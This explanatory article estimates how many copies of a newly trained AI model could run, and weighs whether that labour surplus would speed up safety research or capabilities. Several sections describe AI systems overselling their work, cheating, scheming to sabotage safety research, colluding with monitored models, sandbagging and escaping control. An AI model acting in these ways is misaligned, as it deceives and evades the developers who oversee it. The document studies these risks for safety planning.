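# Inference compute overhang and the sudden abundance of AI research labor

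## What the overhang is and how the number of copies is calculated

An inference compute overhang occurs when the chips to run very many copies of an AI model already exist on the day the model is ready. This happens because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training a model therefore already has the hardware to run thousands of copies, and by some estimates millions.

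This would matter most for a model that can do research. Human researchers take decades to educate, and companies hire them one at a time. Copies of a trained model need only chips, so a company with such a model could add a large research staff within days. This sudden supply of research labor is a labor surplus.

People who study the risks of AI disagree about what the surplus would do. Some hope the copies would complete years of safety work in the window between the first models that can do useful research and models too capable to handle with the safety methods then available. Others expect the company to use nearly all the copies to build stronger models, which would shorten the window. Still others doubt that a sudden surplus would appear, since the first capable copies may be expensive to run or not good enough. Most versions of these arguments start from a count of copies, which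 is easy to produce but varies by a factor of a thousand or more depending on what one counts.

### Training, running and the uses of chips

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer passes enormous amounts of text, and later many practice tasks, through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time to improve the output. Inference means running the finished model. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. It produces one token at a time, and any "thinking" it does before answering also consists of tokens.

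Training compute is the computing power used to create a model, and inference compute is the computing power used to run it. Researchers also need experiment compute to test their ideas, mostly by training and evaluating trial models.

A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task. Copies can share a server, which holds the parameters in memory and uses them to produce the next token for dozens or hundreds of copies in the same step. Each copy adds only its own working memory, a record of the task so far.

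Developers use their chips to serve customers, do capabilities research, and do safety research. Capabilities research makes models more able and includes both experiments and the training of the next model. Safety research makes models less likely to cause serious harm and includes alignment research, which aims at models that pursue the goals their developers intend. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and half for research and development. Estimates of how much of the research half goes to safety are mostly guesswork. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts alignment at 3 to 5% of a leading company's internal research compute, but calls the whole breakdown a best guess.

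OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to final training runs, which produce the released models, according to an estimate cited in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. A developer could therefore run copies on more chips than it used for one final training run, provided it is willing to take chips away from customers and experiments.

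### An older meaning of the word

"Compute overhang" already had another meaning in AI policy. In the older sense, an overhang builds up when something holds back training while chips keep improving. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, imagines a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities that is then lifted completely. Because hardware would have kept improving, developers could train with far more compute the day after the ban than before it, and capabilities would rise rapidly until they returned to their earlier trend. This is a contested argument against pauses. Heninger looked for precedents in other technologies and found none. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts a world where a paused lab catches up to where it would have been with one where it resumes at the old pace, and places the truth somewhere in between.

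An inference compute overhang exists after every large training run, even without a pause in AI development, because the chips to run the new model are already in place.

People define "compute overhang" in several ways, both among researchers and outside the field. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advised people to avoid the phrase or define it every time. One reader listed the gap between the compute needed to build an AI system and the compute needed to run it as one of the meanings in circulation. As an example of that gap, a commenter on the AI Impacts blog said that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train and could probably run on about 8.

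### What the compute of one training run would buy

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for those N counts the active parameters alone. Training costs about three times as much per token, because after the 2N operations of the forward pass the developer needs about 4N more to work out how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens thus takes about 6ND operations. Dividing the cost of training by the cost of running gives

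6ND ÷ 2N = 3D.

The amount of compute used to train a model on D tokens is enough to generate about 3D tokens with that model, regardless of its size.

If a model were trained on 20 trillion tokens, a round number for illustration, the same compute would then generate 60 trillion. To convert tokens into labor, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) starts from a human thinking speed of about 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 60 trillion tokens is 250 million working days, or a million people working for a year.

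This estimate is rough for several reasons. One is that chips do less useful work per second running a model than training one. Training processes all the tokens of a text at once, while a running model has to finish each token before starting the next and spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Dean assumes that training uses 30 to 40% of a chip's peak capacity, while Denain and colleagues assume 5 to 30% for inference. If inference is a quarter as efficient as training, the same chip time produces 15 trillion tokens instead of 60 trillion.

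Other corrections raise the number. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so D grows from one generation to the next and the overhang grows with it. The commenter who gave the GPT-4 figures said that a model three times the size takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. A growing part of training is also reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on tasks and learns from its successes. The 6ND rule for the text leaves that compute out, so a more general calculation divides total training compute by 2N.

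Epoch AI builds an economic argument on this asymmetry, under the name "train once, deploy many". Let T be training compute and I inference compute. The argument makes two assumptions:

- With the model fixed, doubling I doubles output, since twice as many copies run.
- Training and inference can stand in for each other. If a developer cuts T by a factor of x, it can keep output the same by multiplying I by xᶜ. Earlier work by Epoch AI suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

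Together these make output proportional to I × Tᶜ. If the developer's stock of chips doubles, so that both T and I double, output rises by a factor of 2 × 2ᶜ, which is fourfold if c is 1. The factor of 2 comes from running more copies, and the factor of 2ᶜ comes from running better-trained ones, which get more done with the same inference compute. A human workforce can also become more productive through new ideas, but it can't grow by copying trained scientists.

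Epoch AI acknowledges that the tradeoff between training and inference compute usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. For research, though, the first assumption looks like the weaker one. Twice as many copies can plausibly answer twice as many customers, because the customers' requests are independent, but it is much less clear that they would make twice as many discoveries.

### Counting from the chips a developer already has

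The 3D rule gives a total number of tokens. To find out how many copies can run at the same time, one starts from the fleet:

tokens per second = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization ÷ 2N

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak capacity that does useful work. The following example applies the formula to illustrative inputs that do not describe any particular company.

| Step | Illustrative input | Result |
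|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity | 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Useful capacity | 10% utilization | 10¹⁹ operations per second |
| Output | 200 billion active parameters, so 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token | 25 million tokens per second |
| Streams | 50 tokens per second for each | 500,000 streams |
| Research share | 5% of the fleet | 25,000 streams |
| Workers | 100 parallel attempts at every task | 250 workers |

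A stream here is the continuous output of one copy. The last two rows reduce the count from 500,000 to 250, a factor of 2,000, for reasons unrelated to hardware. One row reflects a decision about what to use the chips for. The other accounts for how unreliable a single attempt is, since the developer has 100 copies try the same task and keeps the best result.

The technical inputs are reasonable, if not generous. The standard unit for AI chips is Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice the figure in the example. Denain and colleagues guess that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second.

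The fleet in the example is plainly too small. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. If half of OpenAI's fleet ran models and everything else in the example stayed the same, there would be about 4.4 million streams, which the two cuts at the end would reduce to about 2,200 workers. These figures are a year old. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) pointed to roughly another fourfold increase during the year at OpenAI and Anthropic.

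The number of copies that fit on a chip also depends on memory, at least as much as on arithmetic capacity, because every copy keeps its own record of its task and the chip has to read that record, along with the parameters, for every token. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures the number directly by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can sustain at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip on its GB300 system and 1.4 per chip on the older H200, both with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The example's five streams per chip falls between them. These are a vendor's figures for its own products, but they differ by a factor of about 40, while chips of the newer generation have only about 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic capacity. More broadly, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6 times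 in a year, as of November 2026, compared with 2.6 times for compute.

The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs, because the same hardware can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. Dean calculates this tradeoff for a thousand specialized chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With as many copies as memory allows, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the developer instead spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is then thirty times faster, but total output falls by a factor of about fifteen.

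### Why a stream is not a researcher

The relevant unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that contributes as much to research as one human researcher. The number of streams is a poor guide to the number of researcher-equivalents.

One stream can count as more than one person because it generates tokens quickly and runs 24 hours a day. At 50 tokens per second, it produces 4.3 million tokens a day, or eighteen human working days of thought at 240,000 tokens per working day.

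But a token from a model may not accomplish as much as a token of human thought. Denain and colleagues therefore tried a second conversion, using software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what took a person an hour, or between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a human working day. On this measure, the same stream does between half a day and five days of human work per day. This estimate is well below the earlier figure of eighteen only because the model uses more tokens than a person would to complete the task.

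Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produced around 19 trillion tokens a day in total in 2025. The two conversions give about 80 million digital workers in one case and 2.4 to 24 million in the other. Their combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They also tried an older method, which divides a company's compute by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, and got about 100,000. All of these estimates are for the same company's chips, which are the best-known part of the calculation. Nearly all of the spread comes from the conversion between tokens and work.

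Even the figure of 7 million only counts workers on tasks that the models could already do. Running more copies would not let AI do the tasks that only humans can do so far. Repeated attempts at a task help only if a person or an automatic test can pick out the good one.

OpenAI's own records show that agents' running time can overstate how much they speed up research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. That would amount to quadrupling the research staff if agent days were equivalent to human days, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that the agents completed successfully, more than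 half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such measures.

### The published estimates

Discussions of the labor surplus often cite three estimates. The oldest is from Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. Another is from *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third is from Dean's supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. A fourth estimate, by Denain and colleagues, is useful for comparison.

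| Estimate | Number | Speed | Compute counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky in Cold Takes | Several hundred million, for about a year each | Roughly human | One training run of 10³⁰ operations | 2022; assumes human-level AI around 2036 |
| Amodei | "Millions" | 10 to 100 times human | The resources that trained the model | Definition from 2024, repeated in 2026; no arithmetic given |
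| Dean | 1 million | 50 times human | 6% of a leading company's compute at the end of 2027 | April 2025; depends on the AI 2027 scenario |
| Denain and colleagues | 7 million workers | Already converted into human working days | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | October 2025; only tasks that models could do then |

Karnofsky calculated his number by dividing the estimated 10³⁰ operations needed to train a human-level system by the 10¹⁴ operations per second needed to run it. He adapted both figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of AI by comparison with the brain. The result is 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. The method still holds up, but the training figure belongs to a forecast for the mid-2030s. Dean expects the largest training runs to reach about 2 ×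 10²⁸ operations by early 2027, one-fiftieth of Karnofsky's figure, which would reduce the number of copies to about 6 million. "Hundreds of millions" is therefore the wrong number for a model of the next year or two, because nobody is in a position to carry out the training run it assumes.

Six million is consistent with Amodei's "millions", which he ties to the cluster sizes companies were projecting for about 2027. He gives that figure in his definition of "powerful AI", without a calculation that could be checked. The 50 million geniuses in the same essay, which Fortune (2026) reported, are a thought experiment about national security, not an estimate of how many copies would run.

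Dean's estimate is by far the most detailed, and it depends the most on a particular scenario. Its million copies are for the end of 2027, not for the day a new model finishes training. By then, AI systems in the scenario have spent most of a year improving their own software, and the model has shrunk from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming vastly more capable. For early 2027, closer to when a surplus would first appear, Dean estimates 300,000 copies. His detailed table for the end of 2027 also gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, well short of a million. Dean says this part of the forecast depends far more on the scenario than his projections of chip production do.

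Running a million copies would also require every chip to work at its peak speed all the time. At fifty times human speed, which Dean equates with 500 words per second, a million copies would produce at least 500 million tokens per second. With 2 trillion parameters, each token takes 4 × 10¹² operations, for a total of at least 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. The 6% share amounts to about a million H100-equivalents, whose combined 8-bit peak is also about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. Dean based his calculation on memory bandwidth, which is usually the tighter constraint, but the chips he imagines have so much of it that arithmetic becomes the limit. At 30% utilization, the top of the range that Denain and colleagues use, the same hardware supports about 300,000 copies at that speed, or 600,000 if it can use 4-bit arithmetic throughout. For comparison, Denain and colleagues estimate that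 all the frontier AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, including non-researchers.

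## The view that the surplus could do years of safety work in months

Some researchers see the labor surplus as the best chance of making AI safe in time. In a forum comment posted no later than early 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that cheap, perfectly aligned AI systems that were exactly as smart as humans but ran 100 times as fast could vastly exceed all existing alignment work within a year.

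The first capable copies may well not be perfectly aligned, so a lot depends on whether people can get good safety work out of copies they don't fully trust. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in two 2025 essays that people have a real chance of doing this and should try extremely hard.

### Two feedback loops

The earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, uses a simple model of a single developer. The developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built. Its safety range is the highest level of capability it can handle safely. Once the frontier moves past the safety range, people may lose control of the AI.

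AI labor can drive two feedback loops, one in capabilities and one in safety. In the capabilities loop, models speed up capabilities research, which produces better models, which speed up the research further. In the safety loop, models that a developer can already use safely help it do the same with more capable models, which can then do more and better safety work. Carlsmith wants developers to keep the safety loop ahead of the capabilities loop, or to use the safety loop to restrain the capabilities loop.

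The safety loop covers more than alignment research. Carlsmith lists three things that AI labor could improve:

- **Safety methods.** Copies could do alignment research. They could also find and fix flaws in the world's software, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to break into other computers.
- **Risk evaluation.** Copies could design and run tests of dangerous behavior, and forecast what the next models will be able to do. Forecasting suits AI well because developers can score the forecasts against events and train on the scores.
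- **Restraint.** Copies could help rivals negotiate a slowdown and design ways to verify it, such as monitoring built into chips.

A labor surplus could help even if alignment turned out to be too hard to solve, because it could produce good evidence of danger that might persuade people to stop.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Carlsmith's categories fit the current debate about AI better than they fit future AI systems. He also pointed out that every developer has its own frontier and safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith accepted that the series risks being too anchored on the existing debate, but defended the model as a deliberate simplification. The point about several developers matters for the surplus because copies that make one company's models safe don't reduce the risk from a competitor's models unless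 the company shares its methods or the two agree to slow down.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which models can greatly improve safety methods, risk evaluation or restraint but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Even a wide sweet spot lasts only a short time if capabilities rise fast enough.

Better precautions extend the sweet spot to more capable models. A model that could escape from a poorly secured company might be unable to escape from a well-secured one, and copies could help secure the company.

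If people can manage only a limited slowdown, the sweet spot looks like the best time for it. An earlier pause mainly gives human researchers more time, and a later one means working with models that could already take over. But Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. Early slowdowns might make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice. And a developer that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment gives everyone good reason to doubt the promise.

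There may also be no sweet spot, if the abilities that make a model useful for safety research already make it dangerous. Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where models could disempower people and safety depends on the models choosing not to. Copies could keep doing safety work there, but only if earlier work had given people good reason to trust the copies' motives.

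### The argument in steps

Carlsmith does not number the steps, but the case comes to this:

1. Making much more capable AI safe may take more research than humans can do in the time available.
2. The models that speed up capabilities research can also do much of this safety research.
3. Copies are cheap, and a developer can assign them to safety work at once.
4. So unless capabilities development slows a great deal, developers need to put a large part of the labor surplus into safety research.

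The conclusion is only that safety research needs the surplus, not that the surplus will be enough. If safety takes more research than humans can supply, and the copies turn out to be unhelpful or unavailable, a long slowdown is the main option left. Carlsmith accepts this, but he doubts that anyone can sustain a global pause for long, so he puts the burden of proof on people who would rely on restraint alone.

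### How much safety research is left to do

Nobody has a good estimate of how much research it would take to build a safe superintelligence. In his other essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith says only that it could plausibly take a huge amount of difficult work. Human researchers could be enough if the problem is easy or if powerful AI takes decades to arrive. He thinks it unwise to count on either, which is reasonable, but it means the premise rests on caution about an unknown amount of work.

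Others think alignment is too hard for this approach. Carlsmith reports that in early 2024 the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held that humans should find ways to enhance their intelligence before attempting alignment. Leahy and colleagues argue that the approach gets the order wrong, because developers need aligned AI before they can safely use AI to work on alignment.

Carlsmith replies that humans should aim for something easier than aligned superintelligence, an "alignment MVP", which is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. The term comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who borrowed it from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if humans could build the superintelligence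 on their own, they could build the MVP too, and then let it help with the rest. Humans might also be able to build the MVP even if they could never build the superintelligence without it.

The MVP would also be fast. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2026) suggests that AIs no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, each copy would do two and a half years of thinking in a month. Experiments would not speed up by the same factor, so this is an upper limit on what each copy could add in a month.

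People could build an alignment MVP without handing over control, since they could still review its research and step in when they found problems. This answers part of the ordering objection, because a reviewer can accept a sound result from an AI whose motives are in doubt, provided the reviewer can judge it.

### Whether the same models can do safety research

Models might become good at capabilities research well before they can help much with safety. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving, described an extreme version in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025. In her scenario, the AIs excel at making future models learn more efficiently but can do nothing else. The company developing them would know that progress was speeding up but would have no useful help until a far more general system appeared.

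Cotra takes some comfort that a big part of safety research looks a lot like ordinary machine learning research. Safety researchers she knows were already getting big speedups from AI. She is less hopeful about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. But a model that is good at AI research could also help train other models in the missing skills.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. Developers would still have to get the AI to do the research well. They can train an AI on a task, or improve it by trial and error, only if they can tell good work from bad. How easily they can do that depends on the kind of research.

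Progress in some research can be measured with a number. Capabilities researchers have many such measures, and safety researchers have a few, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In other research, as in biology or physics, people run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and test the predictions that follow. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category, including the finding that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more generally. He calls the rest conceptual research, which includes overall safety strategies and theories of what an agent is. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it, and that method has a weak track record in philosophy and politics.

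### Why Carlsmith would start with empirical work

Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research early because people can check the work. Researchers can also inspect and alter every part of a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and run experiments at computer speed. Many of these experiments need less compute than capabilities experiments, although that could change if safety researchers had to train many large models from scratch.

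The automated researchers would then work on ways to judge conceptual research. In Carlsmith's example, a developer trains a model without showing it some recent results in string theory. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, using methods such as having two AIs argue opposite sides. If they succeed, the method has helped them evaluate work they could not have evaluated alone. Researchers could run a similar test in philosophy by planting subtle errors in arguments and seeing whether people who missed them alone can find them with AI help.

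Each of these tests needs an answer that somebody already knows. The weakest part of the plan is that the method then has to work on questions whose answers nobody knows. Carlsmith thinks an alignment MVP probably won't need major conceptual advances, just as an AI that does physics research doesn't have to be built by physicists. But he also says that deciding whether the MVP is safe enough to use is partly a conceptual question. People would have to make that judgment before they had a trustworthy AI to help.

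### Bad work and deliberate sabotage

A model with no hidden aims can still produce bad research. It may tell reviewers what they want to hear, cheat on the tests they use to judge it, or produce work they can't assess. Carlsmith points out that these problems also hinder capabilities research and the automation of fields such as biology, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. This only partly reassures him, because a company that loses a training run to a bad result can try again, but it may not get a second chance after wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe. He adds that the solutions might come too late to help.

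The problem remained as of April 2026. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt wrote that in his experience AIs often oversell their work, downplay problems and cheat. This is one researcher's experience, but reviewers would have to catch this kind of fault thousands of times a day.

Sabotage is harder to deal with. In this field, a scheming model is one that secretly works against its developers to gain power. It could put hidden flaws into safety research while doing honest work on capabilities, or hold back good ideas so that nobody notices they are missing. Carlsmith sees three ways to get safe research anyway:

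- The first models able to do the research might not scheme. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and their near successors might be built in much the same way.
- Developers might detect the scheming and train it away, with help from weaker models.
- Developers might get useful work out of scheming models by checking all of it and closing off ways to escape. Carlsmith calls this scary and would use it only for as long as it takes to find a way to rule out scheming.

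Checking everything is far more practical for experiments than for conceptual work, which is another reason to start with experiments. Moving the copies to other protective work would not avoid the problem either. As Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a model that wanted the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have reason to do bad work on defenses against bioweapons.

Developers might also limit safety research to models they trust. Greenblatt's *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025) raises the possibility that the best trusted models will be little better than those of 2025. If so, a developer could run just as many copies for safety research, but they would be weaker than the copies doing capabilities research.

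### How quickly a developer could put the copies to work

Even if the copies are willing and able, a safety team needs projects for them and a way to judge the results. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research considers a period when developers can run many thousands of copies, each about as productive as a top researcher. He thinks a span of three months to three years could largely determine how AI turns out, so he wants most of the preparation done beforehand.

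Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that humans designed, from research automation, in which AI comes up with new ideas and tests them. He thought 2025 models could already run many safety pipelines but doubted that they could automate research.

One of his examples is a monitoring pipeline, in which one model watches another for bad behavior. Before a new model arrives, the safety team prepares tests of whether it would collude with the model it is supposed to watch, underperform on purpose, or be badly misaligned in other ways. The team also sets up automated procedures, such as attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. When the model is ready, the team tests it and, if it passes, immediately uses it in those procedures.

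Hobbhahn describes research automation as a progression from well-defined 30-minute projects, to projects of four hours and then a day, to projects that take months and need almost no human decisions. The OpenAI agents described above were partway through this progression in August 2026, since they still often needed human help with longer tasks. Developers have also begun experimenting with automated alignment researchers.

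Until AI can choose its own projects well, human safety researchers could prepare by writing detailed research proposals for future copies to carry out. They would also need good measures of progress, since they might have to choose among thousands of AI-written proposals with little time to understand each one. Hobbhahn suggests asking which safety method could turn a billion dollars of compute into a predictable gain in safety. A team without an answer could have little useful work to give its many copies.

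He expects that AI systems as capable as top researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. Its value is the head start of a few months or years, which would let developers immediately use each generation of models to make the next one safer. Some kinds of work also have to start early because more labor does little to speed them up, such as hardening hardware, changing a company's culture, or getting its leaders to give up compute for a large safety training run.

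Copies may also be expensive for anyone outside the company. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that foundations, which now mostly pay salaries, may eventually need to spend most of their money on AI labor. During a period of very rapid progress, though, the leading company might keep its best models to itself, or charge a very high price because it could use the same chips to build stronger models. She suggests that foundations could prepare by buying chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia. The company could also use the chips that run its own copies to build stronger models, so those copies are cheap only in the sense that it already owns the chips.

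### Redirecting the copies in "crunch time"

Cotra proposes moving as much AI labor as possible from capabilities research to protective work during what she calls crunch time, when AI has largely automated AI research and society may have only 6 to 18 months before radical superintelligence. Protective work includes alignment, cybersecurity, defense against biological weapons, and tools that help people reason and reach agreements. The plan works only if people can see crunch time coming and it lasts at least six months to a year by default. If models went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect the labor.

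Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this plan is compatible with a pause and makes the choice to pause less binary. Nearly all AI labor might go into improving AI by default, and none would in a complete pause, but developers could choose any share in between. A company that slowed down would have plenty of useful work for the copies of its AI. She would much prefer the transition to take 10 or 20 years, with capabilities rising slowly throughout rather than stopping for a decade and then jumping.

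She thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that companies don't follow it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will use AI to help make future AI safe, but she pointed out that none had committed to using a particular share of AI labor for this. A company with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 very smart people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety. She would like companies to raise the share steadily as models improve, so that they don't have to change direction suddenly.

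Greenblatt considers a later and more dangerous step, which he calls deference, in which AIs would do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors and would also make the strategic decisions. He thinks this is probably the best option if developers are in a great hurry, but that buying more time would be far better. He would first use huge amounts of supervised AI labor to make the handover safer. He would also hand over to AIs only slightly more capable than the task requires, since more capable ones are harder to align and oversee.

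Greenblatt hopes that AIs that start out good enough will improve their own alignment and judgment, and then those of their successors. This takes effort beyond what it takes to make AI more capable, and he calls the extra effort a tax. If reaching some level of capability takes C units of research effort and keeping it safe takes another S units, the tax is S ÷ C. The share of all research effort that has to go to safety is S ÷ (S + C). A tax of 10% takes about 9% of the total, a tax of 100% takes half, and a tenfold tax takes about 91%. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be anywhere from negligible to tenfold. He expects it to fall as AI labor becomes more plentiful, because he thinks safety work gains more from extra thinking, relative to extra compute, than capabilities work does.

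If the initial AIs are well chosen, he guesses that they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. He puts a question mark after the 90%, and most of the post assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming, the hardest part. The estimate also assumes that the AIs can devote as much effort to safety as it requires. If a company put 100 of its 100,000 researcher-equivalents on safety and the rest on capabilities, that would be enough only if safety required no more than about 0.1% of its research labor.

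## The view that the surplus would mainly speed up capabilities

On the opposite view, a developer with a sudden supply of research labor would use nearly all of it to build stronger models, leaving less time for safety work than if the surplus had never appeared. This view rests on four claims. A company that assigns AI copies to safety research may fall behind one that doesn't. Capabilities research is easier to measure than safety research, and so easier to automate. Capabilities research also improves the copies that do it. Finally, some safety research makes models more capable.

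### What the view has to show

A surplus could increase the amount of safety labor even if most copies worked on capabilities. Suppose a company has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and a surplus raises these numbers to 99,000 and 1,000 researcher-equivalents. The share of labor that goes to safety falls from 10% to 1%, but the company has ten times as much safety labor as before.

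But capabilities labor has grown 110-fold. Under the generous assumption that progress keeps pace with labor, the next level of capability arrives 110 times sooner, and the company does only one eleventh as much safety research before then. If safety had kept its original 10% share, the amount of safety research would have stayed the same.

For this view to hold, the surplus has to multiply capabilities research by more than it multiplies safety research, and the safety research that still gets done has to be too little. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a member of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute points out that the two kinds of progress have no common unit. Safety research is sufficient if people solve alignment for each level of capability before models reach it. The share of the labor this requires depends on Greenblatt's safety tax.

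### What AI labor does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of AI labor inside an AI company. As of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic thinks 80% is an underestimate, because its tracking has gaps and because automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

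Code output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 through 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

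The training-speed test comes closer to research. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These numbers depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic cautions against reading them as speedups of real training runs. It puts more weight on how models compare with each other and with a human on the same task.

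Anthropic also studied research judgment, which it still considers a human strength. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

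Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, and Anthropic treats it as an early signal.

All of this shows AI labor speeding up work at a company that builds AI, but not how that labor divides between safety and capabilities, because Anthropic doesn't break the figures down that way. It also doesn't prove that the extra code led to better models. A larger training run could produce a better model, which then writes more code, even if the extra code contributed little to the improvement.

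### Competition

A company that gives copies to safety research has fewer left for building its next model, and a rival that gives none could overtake it. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyzes a similar choice. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1. Each process that anyone starts also does expected damage r to both players. If the damage adds up, one player's payoffs are:

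| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Player holds back | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does, so both players start if r is below 1. If r is between ½ and 1, they end up worse off than if neither had started, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. At r = ¾, for example, each loses ½. If r is above 1, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so neither starts.

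The damage from two such processes might not add up. If they either always end humanity or never do, running two is no more dangerous than running one. In that case, if r is above 1, each player does best to copy the other. It is stable for both to hold back, but also for both to start, because a player who holds back alone suffers the same damage without the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who share a house that may be extremely flammable, and who each light candles because the other will do it anyway.

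Conitzer's analysis offers a reply to the competition argument. When the risk is high enough, the players only need to coordinate, and neither then gains by breaking the agreement. But they must roughly agree on how large the risk is. A company that estimates that r is below 1 will start regardless, and if the damage doesn't grow with each company that starts, its decision gives a more worried company a reason to start too.

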